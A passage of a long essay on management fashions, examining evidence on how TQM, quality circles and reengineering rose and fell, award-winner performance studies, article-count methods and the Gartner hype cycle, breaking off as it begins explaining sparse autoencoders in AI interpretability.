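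Reengineering's decline looks different. Bain & Company's *What's today's special at the consultants' cafe?* reports that satisfaction with it plummeted in 1995, as early users complained of low morale, lost trust and weaker teamwork. Use still rose that year, to a peak of 78%. Satisfaction then fell to the bottom of the rankings in 1996 and 1997, and use dropped to 64%. Bain sells management advice, so it had an interest in what managers would want next, but in its account users became unhappy first, newcomers kept arriving for a time, and use fell after the bad news had had time to spread.

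Consultancies were even slower to leave. Jung and Lee recorded 51 TQM firms adding reengineering after 1999, several years after users had turned against it, so a general exodus of consultants did not end the reengineering boom. The business press may have left sooner, since its attention to reengineering began to fall in the mid to late 1990s, at about the same time as use. It is impossible to tell from yearly figures whether journalists or users moved first.

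### What a sober tone means

Writing about quality circles changed in tone from enthusiastic to sober, and Abrahamson and Fairchild take this as evidence of superstitious learning. They infer that people who embrace a technique without good reasons, and think hard about it only when it is failing, have not learned what works.

More careful writing after the peak could equally reflect learning, since early writers had few results to discuss and later ones had several years of them. For TQM, many of those results were discouraging. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Consulting* reports a survey by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little in which only about a third of 500 American firms thought their quality programmes had significantly improved their competitiveness. It also mentions the Wallace Company, which won the Baldrige award in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy protection in early 1992. A writer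 who became more guarded about TQM after reading this was responding to evidence, although the survey recorded opinions and one bankruptcy is weak evidence.

The average tone of articles can also change without any writer learning anything, if the enthusiasts move on to another subject, as the generalists may have done in TQM consulting. For example, if there are 80 enthusiastic articles and 20 careful ones at the peak, and 5 enthusiastic and 15 careful ones three years later, the careful share rises from 20% to 75% even though there are fewer careful articles. Following the same authors through a whole wave would separate this effect from real changes of mind.

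Some writing against a fading concept is heated. Reengineering's supporters had a rival product to sell, and one critic in 1993 called TQM "Deming's Frankenstein". Attacks like this promote the next concept, and a researcher who counts them as signs of disillusionment will overstate how much experience with TQM contributed to its decline.

Managers' later choices are perhaps a better guide to what they had learned from quality circles. TQM involved senior managers from the start, which dealt with a known weakness of circles. But its promoters again relied on success stories, and managers again found them convincing. Managers may have learned something about circles without becoming more sceptical of success stories.

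## Whether adopters gain in results or in reputation

If novelty alone made management concepts popular, firms that adopted them would on average do no better than other firms. Their managers might still benefit, because people can admire a company for using the latest technique whether or not it works. Researchers have looked for both kinds of gain, mostly among companies that adopted TQM. Their findings depend a good deal on how they decided which companies counted as adopters.

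### What a company gains from the name

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, examined 100 of the largest US industrial companies. They searched newspapers and magazines for articles that mentioned a company alongside quality programmes, work teams or employee "empowerment" (giving workers more say over their jobs). They used these articles to calculate "exposure", the number of articles relative to the company's size, and "focus", the articles' share of all press coverage of the company, which averaged about 2%. They also used a list of firms with serious TQM programmes that George Easton and Sherry Jarrell had compiled from interviews, which included 36 of the 100 companies.

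None of the three measures was associated with better financial performance, which Staw and Epstein scored by combining returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies with more focus in 1994 did worse in 1995. Each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with a score 0.16 lower, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.94. The techniques probably didn't cause this. Struggling companies may have been keener to try them, and focus in 1990, 1991 or 1992 did not predict how performance changed by 1995.

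Adopters did have better reputations. Every year *Fortune* magazine asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate the large companies in their industry. The average company in the study scored 6.7 in 1995, and companies with TQM programmes scored 0.35 points higher than others of similar size, performance and earlier reputation. Press exposure and having a TQM programme were each associated with a better reputation when Staw and Epstein held the other constant, so the raters were not responding to publicity alone. They gave companies with TQM programmes credit for good management and innovation, but not for financial soundness or use of assets, which are easier to check.

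Chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses at companies that the press linked to popular techniques, although the companies' financial performance had no significant effect on this pay. The link with press coverage remained after Staw and Epstein allowed for company reputation, so rewards for improving that reputation would not fully explain it. Long-term pay, such as stock options, was not linked to this coverage, perhaps because boards usually tie it to performance goals. Chief executives therefore had a personal reason to adopt popular techniques, though Staw and Epstein had no data on whether any did so for that reason.

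The contrast between results and reputation is less sharp than it looks. The table gives the estimates for companies with TQM programmes in standard deviations so that the two outcomes can be compared.

| Outcome in 1995, allowing for its level in 1991 | Difference between TQM companies and others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | +0.17 | −0.21 to +0.55 |
| Reputation | +0.40 | +0.12 to +0.68 |

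The effect on reputation is statistically significant and the effect on performance is not, but the ranges of the two estimates overlap widely. TQM could have improved both by the same moderate amount, and a sample of 100 companies would be too small to show it.

Reputation scores also follow success. IBM came first in the *Fortune* survey from 1983 to 1986, fell to 354th on the 1994 list after two years of losses, and recovered to 37th by the 1999 survey. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls this the halo effect. Dell topped *Fortune*'s list in February 2005. Two years later its performance was slumping, it removed its chief executive, and commentators blamed complacency. Staw and Epstein controlled for financial performance, but a promising product that had not yet affected profits could have improved both a company's ratings and its press coverage.

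Their findings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies left TQM because the name had stopped impressing people. The press had been turning against TQM since the early 1990s, yet in 1995 companies with TQM programmes were still rated higher than their 1991 ratings would predict. Executives and analysts may have been slower than journalists to change their minds.

Ping Wang, an information systems scholar at the University of Maryland, found a similar pattern in fashionable information technology. Wang (2010) followed 109 large companies over a decade, using press articles and the companies' annual IT budgets. The eight innovations studied included groupware, e-commerce, knowledge management and business process reengineering (Wang, *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, MIT Sloan Management Review). When the press linked a company to an innovation that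 was gaining popularity, its reputation score was higher the following year. Its executives also earned more, but the company performed no better.

Wang also looked at what companies spent. Those that invested in fashionable IT had better reputations and higher executive pay, but their performance was worse in the short term and improved only later. The gains in reputation and pay therefore came before the gains in performance. A company that judged the technology by its early results might drop it just before it became useful, and a researcher who measured only those results would conclude that it didn't work.

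### Companies that took TQM seriously

Easton and Jarrell checked more carefully than most researchers which firms were really using TQM. They used information on over 500 firms, including annual reports, job titles and lists of award examiners, to identify 207 that seemed to have TQM programmes. Fourteen declined to take part, and 17 of the other 193 turned out to have no TQM system. Easton, a former senior examiner for the Baldrige award, interviewed a senior manager at each remaining firm and judged the efforts of another 53 inadequate. More than a third of the 193 firms that appeared to use TQM therefore had no serious programme, which fits what Zbaracki observed about success talk inside organizations.

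In *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, Easton and Jarrell (1998) studied 108 firms that had started TQM between 1981 and 1991, after dropping 15 that lacked performance data. They compared each firm with a benchmark meant to show how it would have done without TQM. Both accounting results and stock returns improved, and the improvement was consistently stronger in firms with more advanced systems. Easton and Jarrell also checked whether the firms had simply gained from cutting jobs, and the data did not support this.

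Companies that used TQM more thoroughly gained more, as one would expect if it worked. This isn't conclusive, because a well-run company with money to spend can more easily build an advanced system and would probably have done well without one. Managers of prospering companies may also have given Easton a more convincing account of their programmes.

Staw and Epstein found no clear financial gain, even though they took their TQM companies from this same list. One reason may be that they measured changes in performance from 1991, but most of the firms had begun TQM in the late 1980s, so any earlier improvement became part of the baseline. Some of their comparison companies may also have had TQM programmes that Easton and Jarrell had missed. Their sample contained only 36 TQM firms, all very large, and there is some evidence that large firms gained less.

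A quality programme can also succeed without making its users more profitable than their rivals. Staw and Epstein cite later work in which Cole credits TQM with unmistakably improving American products and narrowing the gap with Japan. If every car maker halves its defects, drivers get better cars, but no car maker gains an advantage over the others. Comparing their profits would then show no benefit from the programmes, even though any car maker that gave up its programme would fall behind.

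### Winners of quality awards

In *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997), the American management researchers Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal used quality awards to identify effective programmes, because an outside body had examined each winner and they did not have to rely on companies' own claims. They compared winners with similar firms over ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it. The change in winners' operating income was on average 107% higher than that of the comparison firms. The median difference was 48%, which is a better guide to the typical winner because a few firms with very high growth can pull up an average. Sales also grew more, by 64% on average and 24% at the median. The evidence that winners controlled their costs better was weak.

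The trade magazine Quality Digest gives more detail in an article written with Singhal's help. The sample had grown to nearly 600 winners of awards from about 140 organizations, ranging from the Baldrige programme to car makers that honoured their suppliers. Winners and controls did about equally well while the winners were putting their programmes in place, although Singhal had expected the costs to hurt the winners. The two groups' results diverged over the next five years, from one year before the first award to four years after it.

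| Average growth over those five years | Award winners | Control firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 91% | 43% |
| Sales | 69% | 32% |
| Total assets | 79% | 37% |
| Employees | 23% | 7% |

Most of this difference is growth in size. If a firm's operating income rises by 91% while its assets rise by 79%, its income for each dollar of assets rises by only about 7% (1.91 / 1.79 = 1.07). The same calculation for the controls gives about 4%. These figures are rough because they use group averages instead of each firm's own ratio, but they suggest another reason the studies disagree. Staw and Epstein measured returns on sales, assets and equity, and a company that grows fast without becoming much more profitable for its size would show little improvement on all three.

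Winners of independent awards, such as the Baldrige, beat their controls on operating income by 73 percentage points, compared with 33 for winners of supplier awards. Hendricks and Singhal take this as a sign that more mature programmes bring larger gains. Smaller firms beat their controls by 63 points and larger ones by only 22, although many managers had thought TQM too expensive for small firms.

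Award winners are not a random selection of TQM users, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Suppose that 1,000 firms run quality programmes that have no effect on profits, and that 200 of them are about to grow fast because they have a good product. If 10% of those 200 win an award, but only 2% of the other 800 do, there will be 20 fast growers among the 36 winners. That is more than half, compared with about a fifth of the firms that didn't win, and a researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly credit the programmes with a large benefit.

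Corredor and Goñi (2010), in *TQM and Performance*, note that award bodies leave financial performance out of their assessments. This makes it less likely that awards go to firms because they are already successful, but examiners do look at customers, and a firm with a successful product is likely to have satisfied ones. The lack of any difference during the earlier years supports Hendricks and Singhal better, because it shows that winners had not been growing faster all along. But something else could have changed at about the time of the award. Winners had increased their capital spending more than the controls before they won, and new factories could explain part of their later growth.

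Share prices followed the same pattern as operating income. In *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (2001), Hendricks and Singhal found no difference in share performance between winners and controls during five years of implementation. Over the next five years, the winners' shares did 38% to 46% better on average, depending on the control group.

Investors reacted far less to the award itself. Hendricks and Singhal (1996), in *Quality Awards and the Market Value of the Firm*, measured how much more winners' shares rose on the day of the announcement than the market's general movement would predict. The average was about 0.6%, or $6 million for a company worth $1 billion. It was higher for smaller firms and for independent awards. Few other causes can interfere in such a short period. But the method shows only how investors responded to news of the award,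 and they may already have known that the company was well run.

Adams, McQueen and Seawright (1999), in *Revisiting the Stock Price Impact of Quality Awards*, cast doubt on even this small effect. They found only a marginally significant rise in stock price for Baldrige winners, and four companies accounted for it. State awards had no significant effect, and neither did awards between 1992 and 1997. Awards may have impressed investors less as TQM went out of fashion, but the change could be chance, since so few companies produced the earlier effect. Adams and colleagues still thought TQM could reward shareholders, since the gains might come long before or after the award.

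### Early adopters and latecomers

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) separates the two kinds of gain better than most studies of companies. It combined survey answers and records from over 2,700 US hospitals to examine when each hospital adopted TQM and how closely its programme followed the standard form that had developed among adopters. Early adopters tailored TQM to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters adopted the standard form and gained legitimacy, which the researchers measured with the ratings of a national accreditation body.

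For example, an early adopter with slow laboratory results might have aimed its programme at the laboratory, while a later one might have set up the same committees and courses as everyone else, including some it didn't need. Westphal and colleagues expected closer conformity to bring more legitimacy but less efficiency. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, they also expected early adopters to conform less if their partner hospitals had TQM, presumably because they could learn from them what to adapt, and late adopters with such partners to conform more, because by then the partners could show them what a proper programme looked like. The results strongly supported this general picture.

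Like later firms in an information cascade, the later hospitals seem to have copied the programme without understanding why it was designed that way. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' suggestion that latecomers lower a technique's average results. When a technique declines after poor results, those results may therefore reflect the copies rather than the original technique.

The hospitals that adopted late may have had good reason to, since a hospital needs its accreditation. Staw and Epstein point out that hospitals and banks have little choice about following accepted standards, so part of what looks like fashion here may be closer to forced selection. But the companies they studied had no regulator forcing them to adopt and still gained in reputation, so the gain does not depend on the threat of punishment.

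Corredor and Goñi found a similar difference between early and late adopters in Spain. They compared 80 firms that won quality awards between 1997 and 2003 with 720 control firms, nine for each winner, in the same industry and of similar size. Their model has the form:

Performance this year = β₀ + β₁ × performance last year + β₂ × size + β₃ × D + error

D is 1 for a winner in one particular year (the year before, of or after the award) and 0 otherwise, so β₃ is the change in performance associated with that year. The model also accounts for economic conditions that affect every firm. Corredor and Goñi then used year-to-year changes instead of levels, which cancels out anything about a firm that stays constant, such as a good location. This does not remove the effect of other changes, such as the arrival of a better chief executive in the year of the award.

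Across all 80 winners, the award had no significant effect on any of seven measures of performance. Firms that won between 1997 and 2000 improved on five of the seven in the year after the award, including profitability and output per worker, but firms that won from 2001 onwards did not improve on any.

These results are weaker than they appear. The model tests for a jump in a single year, so it could miss a programme that raised performance gradually during the years of preparation. Corredor and Goñi also tested the early and late winners separately, and a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. The early winners were pioneers only by Spanish standards, because the American TQM boom had ended before any of them won an award. If they did gain more, it was probably more because few of their competitors had such programmes yet than because of the idea's age.

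They also asked whether winners had been better firms from the start. Before the award, winners were ahead only on return on assets, and that difference was only marginally significant. An earlier study by York and Miree found that award winners were already financially stronger than their competitors before adopting TQM. Selection bias may therefore be a more serious problem in some samples than in others.

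### What the successful firms had

In *Total quality management as competitive advantage*, Powell (1995) tried to separate the effects of total quality management (TQM) tools and techniques from those of less tangible features of the firms that used them, such as employee empowerment and executive commitment. He concluded that the intangible features, rather than the tools, drove success. Firms that had these features could outperform their competitors "with or without the accompanying TQM ideology."

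This makes some sense, because any competitor can buy a training course or copy a control chart, so neither is likely to give a firm a lasting advantage. A workplace where employees report problems without fear takes much longer to build, and rivals can't easily see how it was done. The tools may still be necessary. A plant with open-minded managers but no data on its defects would not improve much, but if all its competitors have the same data, anyone comparing them will attribute the whole difference in performance to the managers.

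The halo effect is also a danger here. People in a successful company tend to describe its leaders as committed and its workers as empowered, and may describe the same behaviour less favourably after a bad year. Defect rates and training hours are less prone to this bias, so a comparison could favour the intangible features simply because they are harder to measure.

If Powell is right, the name "TQM" is a poor guide to which firms will succeed. Some firms with a TQM programme have the features that matter, others do not, and some firms have them without using the name. A study that compares firms with and without the name will then find a small average effect, as Staw and Epstein did. One that keeps only firms with thorough programmes, or only award winners, will find a larger effect, because those firms are more likely to have the features that matter. Both findings can be correct, but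 neither shows how much an ordinary firm would gain by starting a TQM programme.

### Separating cause from selection

Comparing adopters with other firms at a single date cannot show whether adoption improved results or reputation, since the two groups may have differed beforehand. A better method is to match adopters with other firms on size, industry and earlier profits, measure both groups before and after adoption, and subtract the matched firms' change from the adopters' change. This removes permanent differences between the groups, along with any boom or recession that affects both equally. The researcher still has to assume that, without adoption, the adopters would have changed as much as their matches did. That assumption fails when a firm starts TQM because it has just hired an ambitious new chief executive.

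Researchers could reduce this self-selection problem by comparing suppliers that adopted TQM because their largest customer required it with suppliers whose customers made no such demand. They would need to check that the customers requiring TQM did not also send their approved suppliers more orders, which could improve those suppliers' results even if TQM did not.

The most convincing test would use random assignment. A company with forty plants could draw lots to decide which twenty start a quality programme first, then compare defects, costs and staff turnover before the other twenty join. All forty plants would share the company's reputation, so a better reputation could not explain a difference between the two groups. None of the TQM studies described here used this design.

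Researchers could isolate the effect of reputation by comparing firms that narrowly win a quality award with firms that narrowly miss it. The Spanish award bodies give prizes to firms that reach a set number of points, and firms just above the threshold have nearly the same quality programmes as firms just below it. The main difference is that the winners can advertise a prize. If the winners then grew faster, the award would explain the difference, not the programme.

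## Whether a practice ends when its name fades

If firms keep using a technique after the number of articles published about it each year falls, then only the press coverage has changed, and there is no abandonment to explain.

### How a bell curve can appear when no firm quits

Suppose that 1,000 firms could use a technique and that adopters never drop it. Business magazines publish one article for every ten firms that adopt the technique, because an adoption is news, but none about firms that keep using it.

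| Year | New adopters | Articles | Firms using the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 15 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 500 |
| 4 | 250 | 25 | 750 |
| 5 | 150 | 15 | 900 |
| 6 | 50 | 5 | 950 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 950 |

In this example, the number of articles rises and falls in the usual popularity wave, while use climbs to 95% of firms and stays there. The article count here measures how fast the number of users is growing, and when use follows an S-shaped curve, its growth rate is bell-shaped. Anyone who used the article count to measure use would conclude that firms had abandoned the technique just when it had the most users.

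If surveys of large American companies are roughly right, quality circles did not follow this pattern, since most companies that adopted them seem to have dropped them at about the time articles about them became scarce. The number of articles about a practice can therefore rise and fall in the same way whether nearly every company ends up using it or most abandon it, so researchers need separate data on use to tell which happened.

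Editors also have their own reasons for dropping a subject. Nijholt, Heusinkveld and Benders (2014) found that editors' sense of what is newsworthy plays a vital part in which management ideas they cover. Well-funded magazines could choose independently, while poorer ones were more inclined to work with consulting firms, management writers and advertisers to create interest in an idea. Articles on TQM could therefore become scarcer without any firm changing what it did, because editors were bored with the subject or consultants had started promoting something else.

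Madsen and Stenheim (2013), in *Doing research on 'management fashions'*, review the field's research methods. They think article counts show well who writes about a concept and how the discussion differs between countries or professions, and the data are cheap to collect. But the results can depend on which publications a database includes. If a database doubles the number of magazines it covers, a concept with steady coverage will seem to be growing rapidly in popularity.

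### Comparing articles with use

*Management knowledge in the mirror* discusses a 2004 critique in which the management scholar Timothy Clark complained that researchers relied too heavily on article counts. He wrote that using them to work out what organizations do is rather like studying the advertisements in *Vogue* to find out what the average person is wearing. He cited Alfred Kroeber's study of dresses in fashion magazines from 1844 to 1914. Kroeber had admitted that the pictures showed ideals of dress, and that what ordinary people wore lagged behind them.

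Someone who knew the usual lag between magazines and clothes could still learn something about clothes from old magazines. Swan, in a reply to Clark, accused him of inconsistency, and *Management knowledge in the mirror* points out that Clark had shown the growing popularity of management fashion research by listing the papers, books and special issues about it. This objection seems to deserve less weight than the *Vogue* comparison. Academics write papers as part of their job, so counting papers is a fair measure of their activity, whereas managers can run a quality programme without publishing anything.

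Some of the most direct comparisons between articles about a practice and its actual use concern self-managing teams, whose members organize their own work. *Self-directed Work Teams as a Management Fashion* (2005) found that these teams were briefly popular in the Dutch print media in the 1990s, but the available data on use suggested that they were becoming entrenched in Dutch organizations. University research departments and courses had done much to spread the Dutch approach to designing such teams, which fits Perkmann and Spicer's argument that a practice lasts longer when experts and training support it. The articles first discussed how to design an organization in which teams could work, and later treated teams as an end in themselves.

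Jurriaan Nijholt and Jos Benders also studied self-managing teams, in *Coevolution in management fashions* (2007). According to Madsen and Stenheim, Nijholt and Benders object that much research assumes that articles about a concept and its use rise and fall together, which is not always true. *Using Print Media Indicators in Management Fashion Research* (Benders, Nijholt and Heusinkveld, 2007) deals with the method of counting articles. Madsen and Stenheim cite it on both the practical advantages and the limits of these counts.

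The figures on use have problems too. *Trends in de prevalentie van zelfsturende teams in Nederland en Vlaanderen*, a later study of how common self-managing teams were in the Netherlands and Flanders, drew on six surveys whose designs differed too much to support a firm conclusion about the trend in either place. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that Dutch teams outlasted the fashion for them.

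Madsen and Stenheim explain why better surveys would only partly help. Surveys usually have to record adoption as yes or no, so they miss what firms do under the name. Bain & Company's long-running survey of management tools has this weakness. Interviews give more detail, but managers may exaggerate how much they use a concept. Watching people at work avoids that problem, but many organizations refuse access, and the work takes so long that a researcher can visit only a few.

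### Concepts that never became famous

Researchers also tend to study concepts because they were once famous. Denrell and Kovács argue in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (2015) that this distorts findings about what makes concepts popular, even when the article counts are accurate.

If the coverage of 640 concepts went up or down each year on the toss of a coin, about ten of them would rise for three years in a row and then fall for three. Across all 640, a year's change would go in the same direction as the previous year's half the time. Among those ten it would do so four times out of five, so popularity would seem to have momentum to anyone who studied only them.

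To examine the problem in real data, Denrell and Kovács needed a collection that included failures, so they used the text archive of the *New York Times* from 1985 to 2006 and followed every word that first appeared in 1990 or later. This gave them 662,868 words, each with 17 yearly counts. Some, such as "iPod", became popular and remained so through 2006. Others, such as "Napster" and "Lewinsky", rose and fell. Most never caught on, and only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year.

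They then estimated how a word's expected number of mentions depends on its past:

log(expected mentions) = b₁ + b₂ log(N₁ + 0.1) + b₃S + b₄ log(P) + b₅A + b₆ log(N₂ + 0.1)

N₁ and N₂ are the word's mentions one and two years earlier. S is 1 if mentions rose between those two years, −1 if they fell and 0 if they stayed the same. P is the popularity of the most popular tenth of words in the previous year, and A is the number of years since the word first appeared. The newspaper estimates also allow for a general trend over time. A positive b₃ means momentum, and a negative one means a rise tends to lead to a fall.

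Denrell and Kovács estimated the model on all the words, then on only the 977 that had exceeded 54 mentions in a year and later dropped below seven. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Change in circumstances, other things equal | Effect on expected mentions, all words | Effect, words that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions rose last year instead of staying the same | 21% lower | 12% higher |
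| The most popular words became 10% more popular | 2.0% lower | 0.6% lower |
| The word is one year older | 6% lower | 7% lower |

A rise made a further rise less likely across all the words, but seemed to make one more likely among the famous words, although that second estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Competition from other words also looked much weaker in the famous group.

Denrell and Kovács fitted their model to Abrahamson's counts of articles on quality circles and to David and Strang's counts for TQM. The estimate of momentum was positive for both, but statistically significant only for TQM. The quality circles series had just eight yearly observations and the TQM series eleven, so neither could support much of a conclusion even without selection bias.

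Part of the difference between the famous words and the rest may be real. When Denrell and Kovács ran simulations with the true momentum set at 0.10, the trajectories that rose and fell gave an estimate of 0.122. That overestimate is much smaller than the jump from −0.238 to +0.111 in the newspaper data. They acknowledge that momentum may matter only for things that are already popular, because only those look fashionable. TQM could therefore have had momentum even though most new words do not.

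The estimates for age are more direct evidence on whether novelty drives popularity. Words lost mentions as they got older, at about the same rate in both groups, so selecting famous cases does not fully explain the apparent appeal of novelty. However, a word like "Lewinsky" fades because the events behind it are over, so its decline is little evidence of whether managers tire of a technique that still works. The archive also contains misspellings, which nobody promoted, but leaving out words with only one mention gave similar results.

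Denrell and Kovács suggest that a rise in a practice's popularity might lead to a fall because people who have just adopted it may be more likely to drop it than people who have used it for years. Suppose that 40% of newcomers quit within a year, compared with 10% of established users. A technique that has just grown from 70 to 100 users would lose about 19 of them in the next year, while one that has grown from 99 to 100 would lose about 10. American quality circles would have been vulnerable in this way in 1982, when most of them were new. A promoter who wanted a technique to last would do better to help existing users than to recruit more.

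To avoid selection bias, researchers would need a list of management concepts drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. Abrahamson and colleagues' collection of 579 techniques is a step towards this, although a technique presumably had to attract some attention to be included.

### Quality management after TQM

Certification in formal quality management grew after the press lost interest in TQM, which suggests that a practice can outlast its name. When press attention peaked in the early 1990s, firms around the world held only some tens of thousands of certificates under the ISO 9000 standards. Since about 2009, the number for ISO 9001, the standard that sets out the requirements, has been roughly a million, with some large swings when countries reported late or the counting method changed.

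A certificate shows that an auditor found a quality system that met the standard, not that employees use the system to improve anything. Much of the growth in certification is probably forced selection, with large customers requiring their suppliers to be certified. But a certified firm has to keep records, check its processes and deal with faults, whether or not anyone there still talks about total quality.

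Official recognition became less important in the United States, and Congress withdrew the Baldrige programme's federal funding in 2012. Madsen's review of TQM's popularity cites both *The Baldrige Award's falling fortunes* (2019) and *Six-Sigma and the revival of TQM* (2006). Someone who judged the state of quality management by the award alone would have missed the growth of Six Sigma.

Motorola developed Six Sigma in the 1980s, and General Electric made it famous in the 1990s. Its best-known target is no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Teams define a problem, measure it, analyse its causes, make a change and monitor the process to keep the improvement. The statistical methods derive from Shewhart's and include control charts. Lean production emphasises removing waste more, such as waiting time and excess stock, but it also relies on continuous improvement by the people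 doing the work.

Abrahamson and colleagues list Six Sigma as the fashion that followed reengineering. A factory that charted its defects under TQM in 1992 and under Six Sigma in 2002 would appear to have left one fashion and joined another, although the charts might be the same. Sometimes the practice changed along with the name. TQM was supposed to involve everyone, while Six Sigma gives much of the work to trained "black belt" specialists, so a company that switched could keep its statistical methods but have much less employee participation.

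In *Managing Quality Fads* (1999), Cole made the fullest case that useful knowledge had accumulated. He argued that American companies learned from the quality movement, slowly and with many false starts, because the fads kept managers' attention on quality long enough for firms to find out which methods suited them. In an earlier book, according to Abrahamson and Eisenman, he had compared management fads to doses of caffeine, because a new programme stirs a sluggish organization into action almost regardless of its content.

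A company can gain useful practices from a series of programmes even if most of each programme is useless. Suppose it tries four quality programmes in fifteen years. Each brings ten new practices, and the company keeps the two that help and drops the rest along with the name. It ends up with eight useful practices that it did not have before, although a critic would count four failed programmes. The company's learning about each programme can be superstitious while its learning over the whole series is real, provided that it can tell which practices helped.

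It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the movement. American manufacturers were under strong pressure from Japanese competitors and might have learned similar things without TQM or its predecessors. Studies of award winners and other committed adopters suggest that serious programmes helped, but those firms may have been unusual to begin with. Cole's account is most convincing as an argument that learning can continue after the name fades.

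### A trend across successive waves

Abrahamson and Eisenman looked for accumulation in writing about management, using 12,174 article abstracts from January 1971 to August 2000. They examined five techniques that became popular one after another: management by objectives (in which managers set goals and judge people by whether they meet them), job enrichment, quality circles, TQM and reengineering.

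Two coders built a dictionary of *rational* and *normative* words, using a distinction from Barley and Kunda. Rational language, such as "efficiency", "forecast" and "monitor", ties better performance to formal processes and rewards, while normative language, such as "commitment", "coach" and "belonging", ties it to employees' thoughts and feelings. The coders drew the dictionary from words that appeared more than 30 times, and a computer counted them.

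| Technique, in order of popularity | Rational words for each normative word |
|---|---|
| Management by objectives | 2.3 |
| Job enrichment | 1.2 |
| Quality circles | 1.3 |
| Total quality management | 1.8 |
| Business process reengineering | 2.2 |

The ratio fell by almost half between the first two techniques and then rose with each new one. Abrahamson and Eisenman call the rise a management fashion trend. They compare it with the width of women's skirts, which varied from year to year but also followed much longer swings, peaking in 1858 and reaching a low in 1926. The language shifted when one management technique replaced another, and did not become steadily more rational during the life of each technique.

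Abrahamson and Eisenman also found that each fashion had its own vocabulary. They measured the overlap between two techniques as the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. The overlap averaged 0.65 for consecutive techniques and 0.77 for those further apart. They suggest that promoters need new words to make a technique seem new, but that these words need to differ only from those of the technique managers still remember. This would help explain how an old idea can seem new again after twenty years.

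A trend across four techniques is weak evidence. If the order of the four ratios were random, they would still rise every time in one case out of 24, and Abrahamson and Eisenman did not predict where the rise would begin. Reengineering also ended up close to where management by objectives had started, so the pattern could equally be part of a swing back and forth. Abrahamson and Eisenman did find a similar shift in expert ratings of 16 management fashions, which other researchers had collected.

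The dictionary's scores may also reflect each technique's subject matter. It counts words about machines, computers and finance as rational, so reengineering, which relies on information technology, would score highly even if its promoters made the same kind of appeal as TQM's. And because the study covers only language, it can't show whether firms acted more rationally. Still, the language of one technique seems to depend partly on the technique before it, which is a reason not to treat each wave as a separate event.

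### The Gartner hype cycle

Since 1995, the technology advisory firm Gartner has used a different curve, the *hype cycle*, which continues after the decline. It begins with an innovation trigger, such as a first demonstration. Publicity then raises hopes to a "peak of inflated expectations", and poor results bring them down to a "trough of disillusionment". As users gradually learn where the technology helps, expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off at a "plateau of productivity".

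A bell curve ends near where it began, while Gartner's hype cycle ends well above its starting point. One way to get the hype cycle's shape is to add a short wave of excitement to an S-shaped curve for the technology's growing maturity. For example, if excitement over six periods is 10, 80, 30, 5, 0 and 0, and maturity is 0, 5, 15, 30, 40 and 45, the total is 10, 85, 45, 35, 40 and 45. The total peaks in the second period, falls to a trough in the fourth, and then recovers.

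The hype cycle also explains falling interest as disappointment with early results, whereas in fashion theory even satisfied users may leave for something newer.

It is unclear what a test of the hype cycle should measure. If writers lose interest in settled practices, article counts may never show the recovery that the cycle predicts, even for a technology that everyone uses. Press coverage of a successful technology would then follow a bell curve, while its users' opinions would follow something closer to a hype cycle. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgement, which makes their placements difficult for anyone else to check.

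Researchers have found uneven support for the model. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer questioned its theoretical basis in 2010 and found problems when they compared it with data on technologies over time. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed empirical studies and found inconsistent patterns. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and concluded that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies had moved through the cycle even roughly as expected. Many appeared on only one chart.

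Some of those disappearances may be changes of name, since Gartner can relabel a technology or merge it with another. Others probably failed. In the model, every technology recovers, which may seem natural to someone looking back at the successes, but an investor in a technology that has just lost its popularity has no good reason to assume it will recover.

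## Sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability, from enthusiasm to testing

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, also has named programmes, called *alignment agendas*, that gain and lose followers. One with a well-documented rise and fall is based on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2023 and 2024, many researchers hoped this method would let them read the concepts inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In 2025 several teams compared it with much simpler methods, and it mostly did worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then made them a lower priority. American firms had little time to learn what quality circles did before interest in them fell, but SAE researchers published measurements, so anyone can compare the dates of the results with the rise and fall of interest.

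### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its *activation*, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Reading them one at a time doesn't help much, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the *superposition hypothesis*, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list. The patterns can overlap without much confusion because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

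An SAE is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies the strength of each active feature by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, each z is a feature's strength, each d is its direction and b is a constant. In the basic version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible, where x is the original activation:

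‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight.

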